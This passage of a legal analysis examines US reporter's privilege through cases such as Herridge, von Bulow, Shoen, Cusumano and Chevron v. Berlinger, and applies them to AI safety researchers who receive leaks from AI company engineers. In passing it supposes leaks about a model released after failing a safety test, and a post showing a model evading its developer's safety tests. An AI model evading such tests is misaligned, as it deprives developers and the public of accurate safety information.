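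Herridge also argued that the court should weigh the value of her reporting against a claim that might be worth as little as $1,000. She had some support in *Zerilli*, which has a sentence about weighing the public interest in protecting sources against the private interest in disclosure. But the D.C. Circuit did no such weighing in 2005 when it upheld contempt orders against reporters in *Lee v. Department of Justice*. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist whom the government had wrongly suspected of spying, had brought that suit under the Privacy Act. Some of the court's judges objected at the time that the value of the reporting ought to count. Katsas replied that they had been in dissent, and that *Lee* bound his three-judge panel. He read the sentence in *Zerilli* as a reason for having a privilege at all, and centrality and exhaustion as the way to apply it.

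The full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change the rule. The Supreme Court declined in July 2026 to keep Herridge's fine on hold, and only Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that he would have kept it on hold, according to the docket in *Catherine Herridge, Applicant v. Yanping Chen, et al* (2026). Stern (2026) reports in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that she had paid $14,400, or 18 days' worth, before the trial judge suspended the fine in August and reimbursed her. If the justices reject her petition, the fines resume and the judge could impose a harsher penalty, including jail.

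As of December 2, the Court had not announced whether it would take the case, though a decision was due that week, according to City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism*. Judith Miller, who wrote the article, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for protecting a source. She reported that Fox News has been paying the legal fees of Herridge, who left the network seven years ago.

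Supporters of Herridge say the D.C. Circuit's rule is unusually harsh. *Supreme Showdown* (Turley, 2026) argues that other circuits look at the wider context and that the D.C. rule exposes every reporter in Washington who reveals government abuse. Some courts do consider the press's need to protect its sources, but reporters elsewhere are less protected than this suggests. The Third Circuit's test, from *Riley v. City of Chester* (1979), requires a plaintiff to have tried other sources, to have no way to get the information except through the journalist and their source, and to need it for a crucial part of the case. Herridge could well have lost under that test too.

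A wider balancing test would not help every recipient of an AI leak either. A judge who weighed the value of the reporting would probably give a lot of weight to an article revealing that a company had released a model after it failed a safety test, and less to one describing the model's architecture. A researcher who had published nothing would have no article for the judge to weigh, and could only say what the information might have led to.

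Asking the Supreme Court to decide also carries some risk for reporters. The justices have never accepted the privilege in civil cases, and they could use Herridge's case to reject it. If they decline to hear her case, the other circuits keep their current law.

Earlier Privacy Act cases ended without a reporter naming anyone in court because somebody paid the plaintiff. In Lee's case, five news organisations contributed $750,000 to a settlement in 2006. In 2008 a judge held Toni Locy, formerly of *USA Today*, in contempt in a lawsuit by Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the FBI had investigated over the 2001 anthrax attacks. Her fines were to rise from $500 a day to $5,000, and the judge barred anyone from helping her pay, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Private matters*. The government then settled with Hatfill for millions of dollars, and the appeals court threw out the contempt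 order because the dispute was over. A company suing to find a leaker may not want money, so the recipient of the leak can't rely on a payment to end the case.

### When a prosecutor wants the testimony at trial

Unlike a private plaintiff, a prosecutor in a criminal trial can argue that the public needs the testimony to punish a crime. In the Fourth Circuit, that argument is enough to defeat the privilege.

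*United States v. Sterling* (2013) arose from a book by James Risen, a *New York Times* reporter, that described a CIA operation against Iran's nuclear programme. The government charged Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, with leaking information about the operation and subpoenaed Risen to testify at his trial. The trial judge quashed most of the subpoena, but the Fourth Circuit reversed her, relying on *Branzburg* to hold that no reporter's privilege exists in criminal proceedings (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Grand jury*). Under the decision, a reporter who witnessed a crime must testify about it like anyone else unless the government is acting in bad faith. In a leak case, the conversation with the source may itself be the crime, which would make the reporter a witness to it.

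The same circuit accepts the privilege in civil cases. A recipient in Virginia might therefore be able to withhold a source's name from the source's employer but have to give it to a prosecutor. Other circuits, including the Second and Third, have also applied a qualified privilege in criminal trials, where the prosecutor has to show relevance and need much as a civil plaintiff would.

Risen never named his source. The Justice Department decided not to call him, and a jury convicted Sterling in 2015 on circumstantial evidence, including records of his phone calls and emails with Risen. A reporter's testimony might help a prosecutor prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but with good enough records the prosecutor can win without it. Even if Risen had won his appeal, Sterling might still have been convicted.

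### Grand juries and the Matthew Cole subpoena

A grand jury comes earlier, when prosecutors are still working out whether anyone committed a crime. They don't have to prove that a reporter's evidence is crucial or that they have looked elsewhere. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a person who challenges a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant must show no reasonable possibility that it will produce anything relevant to the investigation. This is very difficult, particularly for someone who doesn't know what the investigation is about. According to the Congressional Research Service, no circuit appears to recognise the First Amendment privilege in grand jury proceedings, except perhaps when prosecutors act in bad faith.

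Judith Miller went to jail over a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors wanted to know which officials had told reporters that Valerie Plame was an undercover CIA officer. All three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel ruled that Miller had to testify. Judge David Tatel thought that judge-made federal law should provide a qualified privilege even before a grand jury, and that this privilege might protect a leak that was less harmful or more newsworthy. He agreed with the result because this leak had endangered CIA operatives.

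In 2006 the Second Circuit let a grand jury obtain the phone records of *New York Times* reporters who had learned of government plans to freeze the assets of two organisations. A dissenting judge explained why leak investigations are a special problem for any qualified privilege. The reporter is usually an eyewitness to the leak, and often the only one apart from the leaker. Prosecutors can therefore nearly always show that they need the reporter's evidence and can't get it anywhere else. He wrote that a test based on those two conditions usually "strikes no balance at all". He would also have required the government to show that secrecy was against the public interest, which is close to what Herridge wants in civil cases. His argument applies equally to an employer that sues over a leak.

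Prosecutors rarely used this power against reporters until recently. From 2001 to the start of Donald Trump's second term, the Justice Department issued grand jury subpoenas for reporters' sources in only three national security leak cases, but by August 2026 there had been four known attempts within a few months, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Reporters Committee statement on subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer*).

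In September 2025 the freelancer, Matthew Cole, and Dave Philipps of the *New York Times* revealed that Navy SEALs had killed several unarmed North Koreans during a failed attempt to plant a listening device in 2019. On February 9, 2026, prosecutors in Newport News, Virginia, subpoenaed Cole for his testimony and two years of notes, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*. The subpoena was not public until the *Times* disclosed it on August 1. The newspaper is paying for his defence.

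In July, Magistrate Judge Douglas Miller recommended that the court deny Cole's motion to quash, a recommendation the district judge can reject. Cole objected, and the district judge scheduled a hearing for November 19, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources* reported on November 18. The motion was still undecided in the latest public accounts.

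Newport News is in the Fourth Circuit, so Cole has both *Branzburg* and *Sterling* against him. His supporters have concentrated on other arguments. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026), they argued in a November 17 brief that the subpoena is too broad because it covers about two dozen confidential sources, and that the Espionage Act, the law behind the investigation, is unconstitutionally vague when the government applies it to journalists' sources. The breadth objection seems easier for a judge to accept, but prosecutors, like OpenAI, could answer it by asking for less.

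### The Justice Department's policy on the news media

Because the courts give reporters so little protection from federal prosecutors, the Justice Department's own rules matter a good deal. Under the policy Attorney General Pam Bondi issued in 2025, prosecutors may again subpoena reporters to identify leakers. Prosecutors are supposed to have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime and that the information is essential, to try other sources first, and usually to negotiate with the reporter. Senior officials must approve the subpoena.

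The policy covers "members of the news media" but does not define the term. A newsletter writer who reports on AI might qualify, but an independent safety researcher or a contracted evaluator would have trouble showing that they qualify. Like the policy it replaced, this one binds only the Justice Department's lawyers. It also expressly creates no rights enforceable in court.

A judge can still put pressure on prosecutors who ignore the rules. On July 10, 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed *New York Times* journalists, two days after the paper published a story about security concerns over the president's new plane. According to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026), Judge Arun Subramanian made clear at a July 23 hearing that he thought the government had violated written protections for journalists, and he threatened to sanction its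 lawyers. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the department withdrew the subpoenas that day after admitting legal errors. The *Times* could send lawyers to court within two weeks, but a researcher with no lawyer might have complied before any judge saw the subpoena.

### If an AI company reports a leak as a crime

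A company that suspects an employee of leaking trade secrets can sue, but it can also go to the FBI, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. If prosecutors take up the case, a grand jury could question the person who received the leak without meeting any of the conditions the company would have to meet in a lawsuit. That person could then lose nearly all the benefit of the privilege, even with a good claim to it in the Ninth Circuit.

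The company would give up some control, since prosecutors decide whether to investigate and whom to subpoena. The crime would also be harder to prove than a breach of contract. The federal statute requires that the person who took the secret intended to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and either intended to harm the owner or knew the owner would be harmed. An engineer who told a researcher about a failed safety test so that somebody would fix it may not have committed this crime. The researcher could give prosecutors that reason to drop the matter, but to persuade them might have to reveal what the engineer said, and perhaps who the engineer was.

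## Who may claim the First Amendment privilege

A judge applies the balancing test only after deciding that the subpoenaed person may claim the privilege. That decision is usually easy for a newspaper reporter, but it may settle the case for an AI safety researcher. The intent-to-publish test, which comes from three appeals court decisions between 1987 and 1998, doesn't require a press card or a salary. In two of those cases, the person claiming the privilege lost.

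### A companion, an author and a wrestling commentator

Andrea Reynolds was the companion of Claus von Bulow, whom Rhode Island prosecuted twice for trying to murder his wife, Martha. After his acquittal in the second trial, two of Martha's children sued him on behalf of their mother, who was in a permanent coma. In 1986 their lawyers subpoenaed Reynolds, who was writing a book about the affair. The documents in dispute were her manuscript, notes she made during the criminal trial, and two investigative reports she commissioned on the children's lifestyles.

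Reynolds said she was a journalist. She produced a press card that Polish Radio and Television had issued in 1979, a letter showing that the *New York Post* had asked her to cover the trial, and a message from a German agency that planned to serialise her work. But she had never published anything under her own name. When she refused to hand over the manuscript, the trial judge held her in contempt.

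Judge Timbers (1987), in *Von Bulow v. Von Bulow*, upheld that order for the Second Circuit. He held that anyone claiming the privilege must show "through competent evidence" that they intended to use the material to inform the public when they began gathering it. A novice could qualify, and so could someone who planned to print a handbill.

Timbers reasoned that the privilege exists because the threat of subpoenas would discourage people from investigating on the public's behalf. Someone who collects information for personal reasons will collect it anyway, so making them disclose it later doesn't harm the press.

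Reynolds failed on every document. She had ordered the reports to check the children's credibility, partly for her own "peace of mind", and her lawyer conceded that her main concern had been to vindicate von Bulow. She had called the notes "worthless doodles" and had gone on making them after her talks with the *Post* came to nothing. The manuscript drew on public material, the unprotected reports and her memories, and Timbers held that memories don't become privileged because someone writes them down later. Some people had also spoken to her in confidence, but she testified that those relationships began before she was writing the book. (She was representing herself at the time, against the judge's advice, and most of the evidence that sank her claim came from her own letters and testimony.)

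This reasoning is about the person who gathers information and largely leaves out the source. An engineer at an AI company will worry about a subpoena whatever the researcher intends, and she cannot check that intent. Timbers could have answered that the privilege protects the flow of information to the public, and that a source who confides in someone with no plan to publish adds nothing to that flow. That answer is fair when the two talk, but less so if the confidant publishes a year later.

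The Ninth Circuit adopted the test in the U-Haul case, *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), when the founder's sons first tried to get the author Ronald Watkins's interviews with their father. Judge Norris saw no good reason to protect Bob Woodward when he wrote about Watergate for a newspaper but not when he wrote a book about it. "What makes journalism journalism is not its format but its content," Norris wrote. Watkins met the test easily. He had published two investigative books and had a contract with a major publisher for the book he was researching, and nobody disputed that he had begun the research in order to write it.

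Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that Watkins should win but thought the court didn't need to decide who counts as a journalist. He pointed out that Reynolds had lost, so the Second Circuit's account of who would win was not a precedent for protecting anyone. He had a point about precedent, although *Shoen* itself is now binding in the Ninth Circuit. By the same reasoning, these cases did little for amateurs. Timbers wrote that a novice could qualify, but the only winner among the three was an established professional.

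The Third Circuit's *In re Madden* (1998) arose from a lawsuit between the two biggest professional wrestling promoters in the United States. Mark Madden recorded commentaries for a telephone hotline run by one of them, World Championship Wrestling, and the other promoter wanted to know who had given him certain information. The trial judge let Madden keep his sources secret because Madden intended to pass the information on to third parties.

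The appeals court reversed, with all three judges ruling against Madden, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). Madden had admitted that his announcements were as much entertainment as journalism, and RCFP noted that he had called himself "an entertainer, not a reporter". His employer's staff also reviewed his scripts and sometimes edited them. Madden had confidential sources and a public audience, so his case shows that these are not enough to claim the privilege.

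### What the person has to prove

The Third Circuit's version of the test has three premises:

1. The person was engaged in investigative reporting.
2. What they were gathering was news.
3. When they began gathering it, they intended to pass it on to the public.

The person claiming the privilege has to prove all three. If one fails, the judge can order disclosure without balancing anything, as the trial judge did with Reynolds, even if the company could have found the name elsewhere. If all three hold, the burden moves to the company. In the Third Circuit, a witness who gets that far and isn't a party to the civil case is close to winning. Brown (2026), in *3rd Circuit*, found that the privilege almost always prevails there in such cases, and that no reported decision of that appeals court has made a journalist name a confidential source.

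Other courts word the test slightly differently. Judge Timbers wrote of disseminating "information" rather than news, and did not list investigation as a separate requirement. Judge Norris asked whether the person was gathering news for the public. As worded, the test is therefore slightly easier for a researcher to meet in New York than in Philadelphia, though no court seems to have decided a case on that difference.

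Most safety researchers could prove that they were investigating by showing that they interviewed several people, requested documents or ran the model themselves to see whether a reported failure happened again. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1977), the Tenth Circuit allowed a documentary maker who was not a salaried reporter to claim the privilege, noting the time and effort he had spent gathering facts. Evidence that a researcher only repeated or promoted what an interested party had supplied would defeat the claim to have been investigating.

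News is harder to define. Norris had in mind books such as Rachel Carson's and Ralph Nader's, and he left open whether the biographer of a recent historical figure could claim the privilege, since such a book might be history instead of news. An Arizona judge had already used a similar distinction against Dary Matera, who was writing a book about AzScam, a bribery sting on state politicians. According to AJR, a journalism magazine, the judge found that Matera had set out to write a biography of one man instead of gathering news. Matera replied that 28 chapters were about the sting and two were about the man.

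A report that a named company released a model that had failed a safety test is news by any of these standards. A general argument about why future models might deceive their developers is less clearly news, even if it depends on something an engineer said in confidence.

The motive for publishing can also count against a person. In 2016 a federal court in California refused the privilege to an investor whose only publications were negative reports on companies whose shares it was betting against. The judge thought the investor chose its subjects for profit rather than news value, according to RCFP's *Others, including non-traditional news gatherers*. A safety researcher who had bet against an AI company's shares could expect the same objection.

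### Why timing is the weak point for researchers

A reporter who calls an engineer at an AI company is nearly always looking for a story. Researchers talk to engineers for many other reasons, such as to get help with code, compare results, give career advice or have dinner. Often they don't know there is anything to publish until the conversation is over, but the test requires an intention to publish before the information is gathered.

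In a hypothetical case, a researcher in Berkeley messages an engineer in March because one of his evaluations gives inconsistent results. She explains the problem, then adds that her company had the same trouble and released the model anyway. In July he decides to write about it and interviews her properly. He publishes in September, and the company subpoenas him.

The researcher has a good claim to protect the July interview. His March messages are probably unprotected, because he wanted technical advice when he sent them. Judge Timbers held that documents open to discovery do not become protected because of something their owner does later, so his decision in July to write an article doesn't protect the earlier messages. The company can ask who explained the evaluation problem to him without asking about the July interview.

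The First Circuit reached a similar result in 1972, before the intent-to-publish test existed. A grand jury had questioned Samuel Popkin, an academic, and the court refused to protect what other scholars had told him as a fellow scholar, because protecting all such side discussions would have made scholars a uniquely privileged class. RCFP also lists a 1990 Georgia case about a television photographer who was a long-time friend of the defendant. Applying state law, the judge protected only what the photographer had learned as a news gatherer. Neither decision controls a civil subpoena in California, but a company's lawyer would cite both against a researcher who had been chatting with a friend.

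The researcher's best reply is that his newsgathering did not begin in March. The three opinions don't define the inception of newsgathering precisely. If he had been writing about unreliable evaluations since January, he could argue that the messages were part of that project even though he had only asked for advice. He might also rely on the word "received", since Timbers's test covers material "sought, gathered or received". Reporters often get tips they didn't ask for, and it would be absurd to deny them the privilege because they had no plan before the tip arrived. So a judge might accept that his newsgathering began when the engineer mentioned the release, if he decided then to publish it. That decision would be easier to believe if he had told an editor the same evening than if he had done nothing for four months.

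Mixed motives make the privilege harder to claim. Timbers required the relationship with the source to have "as its basis" the intent to inform the public. If the researcher and the engineer had been friends for years, the company would argue that the engineer confided in him out of friendship. Reynolds lost partly because people had approached her as someone close to the defence, before she was writing the book.

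Disappearing messages make this worse, because they delete the researcher's best evidence of why he was talking to her.

### Private briefings, forum posts and tip databases

A person who briefs only legislators or other AI companies will probably fail the test, which requires that the person meant to inform the public. A confidential briefing to legislators does not inform the public, although they may act on it for the public's benefit. Neither does a warning sent only to safety teams at rival labs, even if it prevents more harm than an article would.

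But the audience doesn't have to be large. In 1992, a federal court in Massachusetts allowed an analyst who wrote research reports for institutional investors to claim the privilege, so a report for a specialised readership can count as public. A private briefing doesn't defeat the claim if the person also planned a public report. Publication can come much later. Watkins's book had not come out when the Ninth Circuit protected his interviews. Researchers who find a flaw often tell the developer first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. Someone who planned this from the start intends to inform the public.

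The outcome is less clear for a researcher who planned to publish only if the developer ignored them, because none of the three decisions addresses a conditional intention. A judge could find that the researcher did intend to publish, but later, or that the researcher mainly wanted the flaw fixed. The second finding seems more likely if the developer fixed the flaw and the researcher never published.

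A technical post on a public forum raises fewer problems. The three decisions give no reason to treat a web page differently from a handbill, and in 1999 a federal court in Washington extended the privilege to Matt Drudge, who ran a news website. Technical content doesn't rule out the privilege either. In 1975 a court in New York protected the head of *The Medical Letter on Drugs and Therapeutics*, a technical journal with 70,000 readers. A post showing how a released model evades its developer's safety tests could inform the public in much the same way, even if few readers follow the details.

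But some judges are skeptical of claims by people who publish only occasionally. David Sentelle, a D.C. Circuit judge in the Judith Miller case, questioned whether the privilege should extend to a stereotypical blogger in his pajamas. In 2005 a federal judge in Kansas rejected as unsupportable a privilege claim by two men who had written letters to the editor and guest editorials for a local paper. He still applied the balancing test as a precaution, and ruled against them. A researcher whose only post appeared a week before the subpoena would face similar doubts, although under Timbers's rule inexperience alone should not defeat the claim.

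A monitor who collects tips for a database and publishes some of them has a stronger claim than the researcher with the March messages, because the monitor intended to publish before any tip arrived. It doesn't matter that most tips are never published, since reporters also leave out most of what they collect, and the Second and Ninth Circuits both accept that the privilege can cover unpublished material. In 2005 a federal court in Washington protected a publisher of natural gas price indices. Much of the publisher's work was compiling data that companies had submitted, but it qualified because it also applied "journalistic analysis and judgment". A monitor who checks the tips and decides which are reliable and important enough to publish could make the same argument.

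The danger is that the database has other uses, as the intake form did in *Schiller v. City of New York* (2007). After police detained protesters at a New York pier in 2004, the New York Civil Liberties Union put a form on its website asking people what the police had done and what conditions were like. It also referred some of those arrested to lawyers, asked officials for relief and eventually sued. Someone reading a completed form later would have trouble telling whether the group had collected the answers for a public report, a lawsuit or both.

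Similar questions came up when anti-abortion activists secretly filmed inside Planned Parenthood and said they wanted both to publish their findings and to trigger prosecutions. In 2018 a federal judge in California called their claim to be journalists unique but did not decide whether it was valid. He assumed they could claim the privilege and ruled that Planned Parenthood's need for the material outweighed it. An AI monitor who both publishes tips and sends them to regulators should expect the same argument, and would do better to have a separate form for each.

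The Second Circuit might also require the monitor to show independence from anyone with a stake in the story, a condition it added in 2011 in *Chevron v. Berlinger*.

### Records that would show a court what someone intended

The researcher's intention is a question of fact, so the trial judge has to decide it from evidence. The researcher can submit a sworn statement, but the company will point out that it was made after the subpoena. Records from before the conversation are much more persuasive, and most researchers could keep them with little effort.

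A publication history is the most obvious evidence of intent. Timbers wrote that professional experience may be persuasive on this point, and Watkins had two books. A newsletter writer can show years of posts. A researcher's papers and public reports should serve the same purpose, particularly if some of them used interviews. But a publication history shows a habit, and the company can still argue that this particular conversation was an exception.

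A stated editorial purpose helps to answer that. On its tip page, the group could say that it collects information about AI companies in order to publish it, and that it will not name sources without permission. The page would be evidence of what the group intended, and web archives could confirm that the words were there when the engineer wrote in. The engineer has also seen the page, so it is hard for the company to claim that she thought she was confiding in a friend.

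The best evidence for a particular investigation is a dated project plan, such as a paragraph in a grant application promising a public report, an email proposing an article to an editor, or an outline in a shared document with a version history. Watkins could rely on his publisher's contract because he signed it to write the book for which he did the interviews. Reynolds's agreement with the German agency dated from August 1985, about two months after the acquittal, so it couldn't show why she had ordered the reports or made her notes.

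For informal conversations, a single message may be enough. When a chat with an engineer about code turns into a disclosure, the researcher can write, "I'd like to publish something about this without naming you. Is that all right?" This gives her a choice and records that the purpose of the conversation has changed. It doesn't protect what she has already said, so it is safest to send it as soon as she hints that she has something to tell.

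An engineer who wants no publicity may refuse, and then the researcher has no honest basis for the claim. But she might accept if he explains that he would publish only the safety problem, and only after reproducing it independently. The test requires that he intend to inform the public, but not that he quote his source or reveal that he had one.

These records can also harm the source. A plan to "talk to the evaluation team," dated the day of a conference, would help an employer narrow its list of suspects. The researcher can leave out names and workplaces and, if the judge agrees, submit sensitive pages for private review, as Reynolds did with her reports and notes. A researcher should not write or backdate such a record after a subpoena arrives, because it would prove nothing about the earlier intention and could turn a dispute about privilege into one about fabricated evidence.

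### Where the courts have not decided

Many people who might hear from an AI company's employees live near San Francisco, where *Shoen* binds the federal courts. *Von Bulow* binds those in New York, and *Madden* binds those in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The First Circuit, which includes Massachusetts, used the same language about intent in a case about academics. The Congressional Research Service adds only that some courts have extended the privilege to book authors, academics and newsletter writers "in certain circumstances".

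According to RCFP, the Fourth Circuit has not addressed non-traditional news gatherers, though a trial court in Virginia protected a freelancer on assignment for CNN. The Eighth Circuit has no case law on the subject. Courts in the Seventh Circuit protected an author and an advocacy group before *McKevitt* cast doubt on the privilege itself, but RCFP lists no comparable decisions since.

The Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, came closest to deciding the question in 2001. Vanessa Leggett was researching a book about a Houston murder when a federal grand jury demanded her material. The court assumed, without deciding, that a freelance writer could claim the privilege, but doubted that it should cover "a virtually unpublished freelance writer" with no employer or publishing contract. It noted that she had published one article, in an FBI publication, and one short story. Her claim failed,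 and she spent more than five months in jail for contempt. According to FindLaw, prosecutors convened a new grand jury four days after her release in January 2002, and it indicted the suspect within sixteen days without subpoenaing Leggett or her records.

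## Academics, advocacy groups and contracted evaluators

Unlike Vanessa Leggett, professors usually have an employer to support a claim of privilege. Those in New England also have an appeals court decision in their favour.

### The professors Microsoft subpoenaed

In early 1997, Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard began studying how Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, ran its business. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a book about its competition with Microsoft. In May 1998 the Justice Department and several states sued Microsoft, alleging that it had used the dominance of Windows to promote its own browser. Microsoft's main defence was that Netscape had lost its lead through its own mistakes.

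Microsoft's lawyers then obtained the manuscript, in which senior Netscape people described some of those mistakes. Microsoft (1998) announced that the book "seriously undermines" the government's accusations. On September 18, Microsoft subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes, transcripts and correspondence. They handed over some of the correspondence and refused the rest. Harvard supported the refusal because it thought the demand threatened academic research, according to The Harvard Crimson (1998). A judge in Boston declined to order the professors to produce anything more, and Microsoft appealed.

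In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), Judge Bruce Selya upheld that decision for the First Circuit. He reasoned that scholars, like reporters, gather information and pass it on to the public, and that their sources would also stop talking if anyone could subpoena the notes. He concluded that "academicians engaged in pre-publication research" should get protection comparable to a journalist's. The professors met the intent-to-publish test because they had conducted the interviews solely to report their findings.

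Whether the interviews were confidential was a harder question. The professors had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Netscape, but had promised the interviewees only that they could see any quotation attributed to them before publication and correct it or object. A Netscape official sat in on the interviews, and Netscape's managers saw the planned quotations before the interviewees did. Microsoft argued that none of this material was confidential. Selya thought that confidentiality was a matter of degree, and that the promise was enough to justify significant protection for full tapes that nobody else had heard.

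Selya then weighed the two sides' interests. Microsoft had a real need for the material and was not on a fishing expedition. But the book named the people it quoted, so Microsoft could have questioned them directly while there was still time. Microsoft replied that it had questioned one executive, who couldn't remember saying what the book attributed to him. Selya was unsympathetic, given that Microsoft had at least eight lawyers on its appeal brief. In the professors' favor, he counted the harm to future research and their lack of any stake in the antitrust case. The trial judge had also kept the power to examine individual tapes in private, and to order their release, if a quotation conflicted with other evidence.

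A university researcher in Massachusetts who interviews AI company engineers for a paper can therefore claim roughly the protection a reporter would get in a civil case. But the professors had some advantages that she might lack. Microsoft already knew who had spoken and wanted more of what they had said. A company trying to identify a leaker can't question the people a paper quotes if the paper doesn't name them. Netscape had also approved the interviews with its employees, and the subpoena came from a rival. If an engineer talks without permission, the subpoena will probably come from the engineer's own employer.

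Selya gave weight to the promises the professors had made to get the interviews. Many academics already make similar promises, because university ethics boards often require a consent form that explains the study. A signed, dated form is good evidence of both the promise and the intention to publish. It is little help to a professor who hears about a failed safety test while advising an AI company or at a conference dinner.

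### Two scholars' promises that failed

A grand jury can override a consent form's promise of confidentiality. According to American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law*, doctoral student Rik Scarce spent five months in jail in 1993 for refusing to tell a grand jury about interviews with an animal rights activist whom investigators suspected of joining a raid on a university laboratory.

Scarce was a sociologist who studied radical environmentalists at Washington State University, where the raid took place. He answered some of the prosecutor's questions but not those that would have revealed what people had told him in confidence for his research. The activist, Rodney Coronado, had also house-sat for Scarce, so it was unclear which of their conversations were for research and which were between friends. The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt order and did not need to decide that question,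 because under *Branzburg* even a newspaper reporter would have had to answer.

The Boston College case involved a promise of confidentiality that went further than the law allowed. Between 2001 and 2006, the college's Belfast Project, run by the journalist Ed Moloney, recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who understood that the tapes would stay sealed until they died. Moloney's contract with the college limited that guarantee to what American law permitted, but the agreement the interviewees signed did not include the limit.

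In 2011, police in Northern Ireland were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, whom the IRA abducted in 1972. They sought Boston College's taped interviews with former IRA members under a treaty that commits the United States and Britain to help each other with criminal investigations, and the Justice Department subpoenaed the college on their behalf. Ed Moloney, who directed the interview project, and Anthony McIntyre, who had interviewed the republicans, tried to block the subpoenas. In *United States v. Moloney* (2012), the First Circuit relied on *Branzburg* to rule against them and saw no reason to give academics more protection than reporters would get.

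The same court had decided *Cusumano* 14 years earlier, but that case concerned a private company's need for evidence in a civil suit. The college had more success with a narrower argument in 2013, when the First Circuit cut the number of interviews it had to surrender from 85 to 11 after finding that most of the material had too little to do with the murder.

The treaty could also matter to AI companies, because several have offices in London. If British police opened a criminal investigation into a leak there, they could request an academic's interviews in the same way, and a court in Boston would probably apply *Moloney* instead of *Cusumano*.

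The researchers also had little control over what the college did with the tapes. The college did not appeal the first order against it, and the court would not let Moloney and McIntyre intervene. An academic who stores interviews on a university server should therefore find out whether the university would resist a subpoena, and how far, before promising an engineer confidentiality. Federal certificates of confidentiality, which don't depend on reporter's privilege, protect some research data better than a promise can.

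### Advocacy groups and the question of independence

Advocacy groups openly seek particular outcomes, so a company may argue that their investigations are campaign material. In *Southwell v. Southern Poverty Law Center* (1996), a federal trial court in Michigan accepted that a group with a strong point of view could claim the privilege. Ray Southwell, a founder of a Michigan militia, had sued the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that investigates extremist groups and publishes reports on them. The Center was clearly not neutral about militias, but it did investigate in order to inform the public.

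One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, has rejected the privilege in grand jury proceedings. The Second Circuit issued the more influential decision on advocacy in 2011, ruling against the person who claimed the privilege.

In 2005 Steven Donziger, a lawyer for Ecuadorians suing Chevron over oil pollution, asked the filmmaker Joseph Berlinger to make a documentary telling his clients' story. Berlinger followed the lawyers for three years and shot 600 hours of footage. His film, *Crude*, came out in 2009. One scene in an online version showed the plaintiffs' lawyers working directly with an expert who had contributed to a supposedly neutral damages assessment for the court. Berlinger removed all images of the expert from the DVD at the lawyers' request.

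Chevron and two of its lawyers, who faced criminal charges in Ecuador, demanded the unused footage to show that the plaintiffs had influenced the court and its experts. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, assumed that Berlinger could claim the privilege and was not persuaded by Chevron's argument that the film was one-sided theatre. He still ordered Berlinger to hand over the footage, because Berlinger had not shown that the people he filmed expected confidentiality, and Chevron had shown that the footage was probably relevant and that it couldn't reasonably get the same evidence elsewhere.

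Judge Pierre Leval (2011), in *Chevron v. Berlinger*, upheld the order for a different reason. He held that the privilege exists to support an independent press, and that Berlinger had not proved his independence from the plaintiffs. He wrote that people who publish to serve someone with a stake in the subject have "either a weaker privilege or none at all". Leval didn't say which applied to Berlinger, but in both cases Chevron no longer had to meet the usual conditions.

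Leval illustrated the distinction with two imaginary writers. Smith investigates a politician and writes up whatever she finds. Jones takes a commission from the politician to praise him and rebut his critics, whatever her research shows. Smith has the stronger claim to the privilege. In a footnote, Leval added that a journalist does not weaken her privilege merely by publishing something that reflects an opinion she already held.

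That footnote should reassure most groups that monitor AI companies. An organisation that investigates OpenAI because it believes the company is reckless, and publishes a report confirming that view, still benefits from Leval's reasoning. It loses that benefit when someone else with a stake, such as a rival company or a plaintiff's lawyer, commissions the work and can decide what it contains.

Berlinger reasonably complained to Courthouse News that independence had not been a significant issue in the trial court, so he had had little opportunity to prove it. Leval acknowledged that Kaplan had made no explicit finding that Berlinger lacked independence, but inferred one from Donziger's request and the altered scene. Berlinger swore that he had kept full editorial control and had rejected other changes, but Kaplan did not have to believe him. After this decision, a group that claims the privilege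 in New York should submit evidence of its independence at the start, even if nobody asks for it.

In 2025, OpenAI tried to identify the funders of The Midas Project. If the group claimed the privilege under Second Circuit law, it would have to prove its independence, and OpenAI could then argue that it needed the funding records to test that independence. Groups like this could therefore risk revealing their donors by trying to protect their sources.

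The group could reduce the risk by offering a sworn statement from its director and the grant agreements for the report. Leval mentioned evidence of editorial and financial independence as the kind that would help. A general grant from a foundation concerned about AI should cause few problems if the group chooses its own investigations. A grant from an AI company for a report on its competitor would be much harder to defend, especially if the company could review the draft.

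Sources can have a stake as well. Nearly everyone who contacts an advocacy group wants it to publish something, and Leval made clear that a solicited journalist can still qualify for the privilege. An engineer who offers a tip about a failed safety test and lets the group decide what to do with it is an ordinary source. If she is also suing her employer, asks the group to support her case and removes an inconvenient paragraph from the report, her role begins to resemble Donziger's.

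Groups also have good reason to let a source see a draft, because she may notice a date or technical detail that would identify her. The Netscape interviewees could review their quotations, and Selya treated that as a sign of confidentiality rather than control by the source. Berlinger's change was different because it hid something that could have damaged the plaintiffs' lawsuit. A group that removes a detail to protect an engineer should keep a note of the reason, preferably without repeating the detail.

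### A rating agency that worked for its clients

Contracted evaluators have no precedent as close as *Cusumano*. The nearest involves Fitch, a credit rating agency that charges companies for an opinion on how risky their securities are. At the time of the case, Fitch posted its ratings free on its website for a short period before moving them to a paid archive.

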